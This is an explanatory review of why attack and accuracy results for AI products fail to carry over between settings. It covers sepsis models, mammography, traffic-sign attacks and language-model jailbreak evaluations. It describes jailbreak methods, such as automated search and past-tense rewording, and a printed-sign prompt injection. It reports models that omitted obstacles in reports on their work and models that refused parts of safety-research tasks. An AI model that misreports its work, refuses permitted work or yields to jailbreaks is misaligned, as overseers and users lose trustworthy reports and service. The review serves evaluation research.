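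Research on poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, makes similarly generous assumptions. Of the 16 papers in another literature survey that Grosse and colleagues used, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data in 13 and even more in the other three. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could reach their training data. But outsiders might reach it indirectly, since some companies collect data from public sources and nearly half of the respondents adapted models that someone else had trained.

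Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they examined were possible in at least some companies. They warn that the real threat may be greater than the survey suggests, because respondents could report only the routes they knew about. The sample leans towards Europe. They did not survey people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey offers little guidance on products built on closed language models.

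*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, meaning inputs that mislead a finished model, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

*You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have no immediate need for models hardened against attack. Hardening can multiply the computation needed for training by 100 or more, and it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

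They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by hardening the model. Assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. Leaving training costs aside, the hardened model is worth using only if z is less than A × p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

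The answer is sensitive to how much harm an attack does. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the same calculation gives an acceptable loss of about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference in harm can be even larger, as when a bank lends money to a fraudster who moves it abroad. They say that banks, governments and companies whose models other firms build on, in particular, should take robustness seriously.

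For everyone else, Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures outside the model. In one of their eight case studies, criminals in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a tax office's facial recognition, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Requiring people to register in person would have reduced the risk without any change to the model. In another case, attackers could study a malware detector for as long as they liked because the company sold it to home users. Raff and colleagues consider a hardened model one of the few workable defences in that case.

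The weak point of the argument is p. Raff and colleagues assign likelihoods to types of attack by their own judgement, and they rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, although practitioners list it among their main concerns. p can also change for the same product, because attackers can turn to a method once it becomes cheaper than the alternatives. A company that has seen no attacks therefore can't assume that p will stay near zero. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand to at least estimate the current rate.

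### Laboratory weaknesses as warnings

Raff and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough time and resources will eventually succeed, and that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model itself will become the easiest way to compromise a system. On this view, a weakness in an academic model is an early warning even if today's attacks fail on commercial products.

An attack that transfers poorly can be followed by one that works on commercial systems, as has already happened with traffic sign recognition. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 2019 method of faking signs in simulation. It worked 98.6% of the time on the model it was designed for and mostly less than 5% of the time on others. The paper's new method made a false sign appear on the display in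 97% of runs on two commercial vehicles from leading brands. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier vehicle study. Judging the danger of false signs by the 2019 attack's poor transfer would therefore have underestimated the danger six years later.

The same study shows that one success is not always enough to fake a sign. In a simulated driving system, the new attack made the car stop in all ten runs. The older attacks never did, because the system recognised their false signs only from close up, too late to affect its driving. Defences also had drawbacks. One reduced the new attack's success rate to 44%, but it also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%.

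Some warnings concern products that are not yet common. In 2026 researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, showed that written instructions on a sign could mislead driving models that read text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports a success rate of 81.8% on DriveLM. Despite the headline, the team tested no production cars. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, explains that they used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and that existing vehicles are not necessarily at risk yet. A carmaker that plans to adopt such models can still use the finding to test for the weakness before selling cars that rely on them.

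Defenders also adapt their systems, and few studies allow for this. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods that use attack techniques for protection, such as altering a portrait so that facial recognition fails on it. Most of the tests used an opponent who changed tactics only slightly or not at all, and there was little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. A company that updates its facial recognition could become able to recognise people in altered portraits they have already published.

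Results from products can therefore become outdated whether the attacks succeeded or failed. Wang and colleagues reported the successful attacks to the vulnerable car's manufacturer, which may since have fixed the weakness. The 28 failures involved attacks published between 2018 and 2022, and they don't rule out that a newer attack could succeed against the same cars.

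## Commercial products measured again where they are used

Customers who measure a commercial product themselves can compare its performance with the developer's figures. Hospitals have done this repeatedly with a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. The model's developer, Epic Systems, sells hospitals electronic record systems and offers prediction models that run inside them. Epic held 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

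Epic trains these models on data from a small number of hospitals, so most customers use them at sites that supplied none of it. It released the first version of the sepsis model in 2018, developed on records from three unnamed healthcare organisations. The model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8. Epic's documentation, available only to customers, lists an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites.

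### Epic's figure and Michigan's

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system and found an AUROC of 0.63. Hundreds of US hospitals had already installed the model.

At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of these, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Antibiotics came late in only 183 of those 843 stays, so about one flagged stay in 38 offered a clear chance to improve on what doctors were already doing.

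Epic's figure and the 0.63 measure different things, so the drop between them does not by itself show a failure to transfer. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh considers Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals, though he does not call the company's analysis wrong.

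The prediction target changed along with the setting, because sepsis was defined differently. A hospital could have noticed this before buying the model by asking how Epic defined sepsis, as well as how well the model predicted it.

### Predictions that come too late

The choice of which scores to count matters even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 stays at the same hospital system in three ways:

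| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same model, hospital and patients. The highest AUROC is above any that Epic reported, and the lowest is slightly worse than chance.

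The model uses records of what doctors do, including the antibiotics they order. When a doctor suspects sepsis and starts treating it, the score rises, so a test that includes those later scores partly measures the doctor's judgement. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Part of the drop may instead occur because early scores are based on less information, which would handicap any model.

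Epic told Becker's, a healthcare news outlet, that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and had published evidence of benefits to patients. Such benefits are compatible with a poor AUROC. An alarm that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still get antibiotics to the patient sooner, for example by alerting a pharmacist. But the benefit would depend on how the hospital responds to alarms, and a hospital with a different routine could not count on it.

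### Nine hospitals and one method

A comparison between hospitals is more informative when one team applies the same method at all of them. Patrick Lyons and colleagues did this at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital from Lyons's team. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, which was below Epic's range at every hospital and little better than chance at the worst one.

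The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%, and 0.72 at the two with rates below 5%. The pattern did not always hold, since the AUROC was 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% but 0.60 at one with a rate of 6.5%.

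A higher sepsis rate does not by itself lower the AUROC, because the AUROC compares patients with sepsis to patients without it. The researchers suggest that sepsis is hard to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. For example, a patient recovering from chemotherapy may have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis. If this explanation is right, the model performs worst at the hospitals where sepsis is most common.

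### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues gathered 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Five models had at least two studies each:

| Model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Lowest and highest single results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 and 0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
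| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 and 0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 and 0.65 |

The deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care, performed about as well as Epic reported. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models, the confidence intervals of the measured and reported figures did not overlap, so Patel and colleagues conclude that these models performed worse than Epic reported.

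The conclusion is firm for sepsis and weaker for readmission. Epic's interval for the readmission model starts at 0.73 and the pooled interval ends at 0.73, so the two are separate only before rounding. The model scored 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals run by Duke University. The lowest result came from an unusual group of 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital.

For the end-of-life index, two of the three studies included only cancer patients. Ranking people by risk of death is harder when all of them are seriously ill. The third study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89 but still below it. The appointment model fell further short than the readmission model, but Epic published no confidence interval for it, so Patel and colleagues could not make the same comparison.

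A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly at a particular hospital. The deterioration index matched Epic's figure overall, but it scored 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients and between 0.72 and 0.85 at seven hospitals in a single study. For all five models, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance.

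The pooled sepsis figure is also flawed because it almost certainly counts many stays twice. It includes both Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods at the same hospital system. However, the nine-hospital results supply most of the patients and point the same way.

One Epic model, which predicts death in intensive care, did perform nearly as well as its documentation reported. In a single study of 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic, it had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.90 in the documentation.

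### A second version

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model. It uses a different type of algorithm and lets each customer tune the model on its own past patients. Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Company staff had told the researchers in an online meeting that the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

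| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the vendor's range was about right for two systems and too low for the other two. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14% at 60% sensitivity. When the researchers excluded scores from after doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Version 1 had dropped below chance in a similar test at Michigan.

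### Why a copied threshold fails

A hospital that installs version 2 has to choose an alert threshold, and if it copies one from a hospital that has already tested the model, it can miss more cases. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would no longer raise an alarm for Michigan patients whose scores peaked between 14 and 36. Some of those patients have sepsis, so Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

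If Emory instead used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch at least as many cases, but it would add an alarm for every patient whose score peaked between 14 and 36. At Emory's threshold of 37, staff already deal with three false alarms for each true one.

A vendor's standard threshold has the same weakness. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. At Michigan, this would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases, because reaching 60% there requires a threshold of 14. At the other three systems, it would catch at least 60% but raise extra alarms.

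Even hospitals that aim for the same sensitivity need different numbers of staff to respond to alarms. Michigan's figures imply that about 190 patients per 1,000 encounters have an alarm, 25 of them with sepsis, compared with about 54 at MetroHealth, 11 of them with sepsis.

Adjusting for prevalence would not solve the problem either. After exclusions, 4.1% of Michigan encounters involved sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth. A Michigan buyer who combined MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity with the local sepsis rate would expect a positive predictive value above 35%. The actual value was 13%, because specificity was 13 percentage points lower at Michigan.

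Epic's end-of-life index shows the same problem, with no local tuning to confound the comparison. Patel and colleagues compare two studies that both used a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, the index had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70%. Among older people in the south-eastern United States, the figures were 23% and 98%.

### Tuned models and missing cases

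All four health systems had tuned version 2 on their own patients before the test. The results therefore describe four related models, and a score of 30 might not mean the same thing in Oregon as in Ohio. This may explain part of the spread in thresholds. The study also supports a claim about Epic's model with local tuning, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the model without it.

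Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned model at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the tuned models, and at a threshold of 25 it caught 62% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 14.5%. So local tuning may not be essential for a good AUROC. But the tuned models were tested at other hospitals, with a slightly different definition of sepsis, so the comparison can't show how much tuning would have helped at any one hospital.

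The exclusions matter more for a hospital that wants to know how many patients the model will miss. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet, because these scores are unreliable. They therefore had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

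At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the 69.9% of cases that were not excluded, or 42% of all cases if the excluded ones count as missed. At Emory, where the exclusions were smallest, the same calculation gives 54%. Counting every excluded case as missed may be too harsh, since doctors might recognise many of these patients on arrival without the model's help. But a hospital with a slow laboratory would have more patients without a usable score, and neither the AUROC nor the 60% sensitivity would show this.

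Testing a product in use can also overstate its accuracy. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alarm could count as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. The effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, and the hospitals had already been using alarms from version 1. Silent validation avoids the problem because staff never see the scores.

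### Patients who go home

Including many patients who are unlikely to have sepsis can substantially raise a model's AUROC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent test of version 2 at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, which had trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. The overall AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis that the model was trained to predict. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 0.75.

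The difference arises because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. These easy cases raise the AUROC, as harmless nodules do in lung cancer screening, but the increase matters little to a hospital that wants alarms for the patients on its wards.

Results for the Epic model are hard to compare over time because the studies covered different kinds of patients. The early Michigan studies covered people admitted to hospital, while the 2026 study of four systems also included emergency patients. That may help to explain why version 1 reached 0.84 at one of the four, higher than any figure Epic had claimed for it. Version 2 is clearly better, because it outperformed version 1 on the same patients, but the rise from 0.63 in 2021 to as much as 0.92 in 2026 exaggerates the improvement.

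The AUROC also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions in common use in the United States. With the same scores for the same patients, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance.

### How alarms reach the staff

Most of these figures count each hospital stay as one case, judged by whether its highest score was high enough. Nurses and doctors, however, get a new score every 15 minutes, and each one can raise an alarm. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also assessed the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alarms for each correct one.

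Other teams found smaller drops. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for individual scores over the same eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Both tested tuned models and pooled the scores from all hours, whereas Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged them. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

Hospitals often reduce the burden of alarms by silencing the model for some hours after each one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the hourly AUROC fell further, to 0.53. They think early false alarms, common in patients who later develop sepsis, had silenced the correct alarms that would have followed. The hospital chooses this setting, and evaluating the model alone would not reveal its effect.

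### A sepsis model that did transfer

Duke University's Sepsis Watch has a more encouraging record. Duke trained this neural network on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and began using it in 2018. Two years later, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* acknowledged that experience from a single centre might not apply elsewhere.

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The visits took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. At Duke it had been 0.882 on held-out patients and 0.943 on patients from a later period.

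The alert threshold carried over fairly well too. The preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for each department at a range of thresholds. At 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, they were as follows:

| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 84% | 20% |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 82% | 19% |
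| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 86% | 18% |
| Green | 1.0% | 91% | 13% |

One threshold would have worked for all four, with somewhat more false alarms at Green, where sepsis was rarest. The study describes no local tuning, so its results are better evidence than those for Epic's version 2 that a fixed model can work across health systems.

This does not establish that Sepsis Watch is the more robust product. The four departments belong to one health system, while the Epic study covered four separate health systems. Valan and colleagues also tested only emergency patients, for whom sepsis is easier to predict. Their team included members of the Duke institute that developed the model. They used stored records, so they did not measure what happens when staff respond to the alarms.

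### A randomised trial of mammography

A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of a product and the people who use it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it, and supported them in detecting cancers.

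Screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% without it. The specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI helped find more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so AI-supported screening passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

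These figures imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The gain of 1.4 is much larger than the fall of 0.2 in interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within about two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can distinguish these possibilities.

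For a buyer, this is far stronger evidence than an AUROC from stored images. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the AI-supported procedure is the likely cause of the difference. But it does not ensure that a result from Swedish women, radiologists and X-ray machines will hold elsewhere. In a country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI would be compared with a different standard procedure, so the benefit could be larger or smaller. Less experienced radiologists might gain more from the system's marks, or might be more easily misled by them. The result is also specific to the version and settings that the trial used in 2021 and 2022.

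The X-ray machine is a particular concern. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) notes that most studies of AI in screening test one algorithm at one site with one manufacturer's machine. It compared several machines and found that performance differed considerably between them.

### The same kind of tool in a public health service

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated version 1.2 of a Google mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, first on old images and then in live use. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services, the system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each one. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

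The team then connected the system to live screening at 12 sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without influencing anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibrating, even though the retrospective result was large and favourable and came from the same health service. The silent run allowed the team to discover this before any patient was affected.

The 54.1% here and the 80.5% in Sweden do not mean that the Swedish system was better. The British study followed women for 39 months, which leaves more time for missed cancers to appear, and it compared the AI with a single radiologist, whereas the Swedish figure is for radiologists and AI working together.

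### Cameras that look for faces and number plates

Police forces that buy facial recognition systems face a similar problem with thresholds. Unlike in a hospital, the length of a watchlist also affects the number of false alarms, because the camera compares each passer-by with every face on the list.

Suppose an independent test finds that the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. About one innocent passer-by in 1,000 would trigger an alarm if the watchlist had 1,000 faces, and about one in 100 if it had 10,000. If 50,000 people walk past in a day, the longer list raises the expected number of false alarms from about 50 to about 500, even though the software, camera and crowd are the same. A force that relies on someone else's test therefore needs to know the length of the watchlist as well as the threshold.

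A proper test must also count the people on the watchlist whom the system fails to recognise. In ordinary use nobody would notice these misses, because they trigger no alarm. Evaluators can count them by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the camera at known times.

### Reading an incident report

Many failures of public-sector systems become known through a complaint, a court case or a news story rather than a test. Such reports can show that a failure is possible under real conditions. For example, the tax fraud in China that Raff and colleagues describe shows that criminals could fool the tax office's facial recognition. Incident reports can also reveal the cause of a failure, which a test score rarely does.

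The value of the criminals' false invoices measures the harm, but it does not show how often the failure happens. To work out what share of attempts succeeded, an investigator would also need to know about the unsuccessful attempts, which seldom make the news.

The same difficulty arises when there are several reports. Suppose newspapers report that police stopped five drivers in one year because cameras had misread their number plates. That is one known wrongful stop per 200,000 readings if the cameras read a million plates that year, but one per 20 million if they read 100 million. The true rate of wrongful stops is higher if some drivers never complained. The cameras' error rate is higher still, because officers will have noticed some misreadings before stopping anyone, and because most misread plates match no car police are looking for.

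Comparing two products by their incidents is therefore risky, because the one with more reports may just have more users or be watched more closely by journalists. For the same reason, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, especially for failures that leave no trace, such as missed matches.

An incident report is most useful as a guide to what to test next. If the camera misread an 8 as a B on a worn plate belonging to one of the five drivers, an evaluator could photograph 300 worn plates and count the errors. Six misreadings would put the error rate for worn plates at about 2%. Multiplying this rate by the share of worn plates in local traffic would give an estimate of how much they add to the camera's overall error rate.

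## Tests of general-purpose models that others build on

Unlike a sepsis model or a number-plate camera, a general-purpose model can do many jobs. A language model, for example, can draft a contract, discuss a rash or write software, and other organisations build their own products on it. Researchers usually publish a robustness result under the model's name alone, but customers may be using a different version from the one tested, with different instructions, tools and filters.

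### One name, many configurations

Suppose a university team finds that a language model resists jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make it do something its developer trained it to refuse. A bank then builds a complaints assistant on the model. The bank adds a system message (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), connects the model to customer records, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the bank's own letters. It rents the model from a cloud company instead of the developer, and a few months later the developer releases an update. Any of these changes could affect the model's resistance to jailbreaks, and the university team tested none of them.

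Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how much such details can matter. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. They used a published program that searches for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request, and counted an attack as successful if any of its many attempts worked. Between runs they changed only details that papers often leave out:

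| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Baseline: chat template recommended by Meta, the model's developer, with a strict filter on the attack text | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Looser filter from a widely used attack program | 78% |
| Attack text may include characters outside the basic English set | 73% |
| Parameters rounded to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
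| No system message | 47% |

Removing the system message had the largest effect and made the model more resistant. The bank writes its own system message, so it has no reason to expect either 77% or 47%.

The other rows matter to anyone who rents an open model, because two companies could host the same model under the same name but use different chat templates and round its parameters differently. A chat template is the formatting that marks where the user's words end and the model's begin, and rounding the parameters makes a model cheaper to run. Beyer and colleagues varied these settings in a laboratory and did not measure commercial hosts, so their figures show only what effect such differences can have.

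Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Jailbreak test sets usually contain only 100 to 500 requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. Chance could therefore explain a gap of four points, but not one of 30.

An update can also change a model's behaviour in several ways at once. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report on two models it released in November 2026. Both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intended. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by changing which requests they refuse. A company that relied on tests of GPT-6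 Astra would have missed both problems.

Evaluators sometimes test a version of a model that customers never use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases, but two models often refused to do some of the work. One of the two was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can keep training a model after sharing a snapshot, so the released version may refuse more or less often than the one tested.

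The evidence on fine-tuning is more limited. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned three image classifiers on several datasets and then attacked them. After fine-tuning on handwritten digits, MobileNet's lowest accuracy under one attack was 70% and ResNet50's was 32%. After fine-tuning on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the order reversed, with 14% for MobileNet and 23% for ResNet50. An organisation that chose its base model from the digit results would have picked the less robust one for photographs. The project was small and the datasets differ in difficulty, so these results are only weak evidence of how fine-tuning might affect a language model's robustness.

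A single product name can cover several models. In November 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 multi-step professional assignments, and reported that Astra led by 5.5 percentage points. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Fable's score covered only 113 of the tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. If Fable had averaged 50% on the 113 tasks, including the other nine could have put its score anywhere from 46% to 54%. Excluding them makes sense for judging Fable's own ability, but a customer with similar tasks would also get answers from the fallback model.

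### Testing a closed model from outside

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers who attack closed models with only black-box access also cannot tell whether a gain in robustness comes from the model or from something the provider has placed around it.

Suppose a closed model complied with 40 of 100 harmful requests last month and complies with 10 today. The developer may have trained the model to refuse 30 more, or it may have left the model unchanged and added a filter that blocks 30. The evaluator counts 10 in both cases. Suppose an attacker then rewords the requests so that they get past any filter but the model responds to them as before. The count stays at 10 if the developer retrained the model and returns to 40 if it added a filter. The difference also matters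 to a customer who reaches the model through another company, because that company may run a different filter or none.

In 2023, researchers showed that attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest closed ones, and some developers soon updated their models to resist the attacks. Schwinn and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether these models became fundamentally more robust or hidden measures now obscure the weakness.

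Results from closed models are also hard to repeat. Evaluators usually cannot force the model to give the same output each time, and the developer may change or withdraw the version they tested. If a second team finds a different success rate, it cannot easily tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed. Many studies use a closed language model to judge which answers are harmful, so an update to the judge can change the score even when the tested model has stayed the same.

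A low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak. Researchers with full access to an undefended image classifier could generally defeat it completely, but automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no special defence, and people still do better by hand. For example, people found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense worked on most leading models of the time. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that testing with automated attacks overestimates robustness.

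They recommend that academics work mainly on open models and simpler tasks. For example, researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret phrase, then test whether an attack can extract the key. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is harmful, and another team can repeat it exactly.

The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss, is that attackers usually have to get past input filters, output checks and account monitoring as well as the model itself. A test with a hidden key can show which attack methods are improving, but it cannot measure the failure rate of a deployer's product. Tests of the product itself can, as long as the product stays the same. Schwinn and colleagues therefore also suggest that developers offer researchers fixed versions of closed models for a guaranteed period. That would make results repeatable, though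 it would not reveal what filters are in place.

### Scores of 70% and 100% for one model

The test setup can matter as much as the model, even when nobody is attacking the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

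ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the difference for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers:

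| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting made almost no difference with the adapted setup, but it moved the score by 45 points with the standard one, where low effort did worse than none. The adapted setup also cost less at every effort level. An organisation that had studied only the standard results might have paid for maximum effort to solve a problem that better handling of the conversation would have removed.

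The choice of setup can change which model scores higher. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran its model with two settings, one that retained its reasoning and one that condensed old text, and got 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them clearly. He rules out setups built for the benchmark.

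ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the standard setup compares models from different developers under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer provides. Deployers learn more from the score whose setup is closer to their own software. A firm whose program discards the model's reasoning after every step might get results closer to the lower score, even with the same model.

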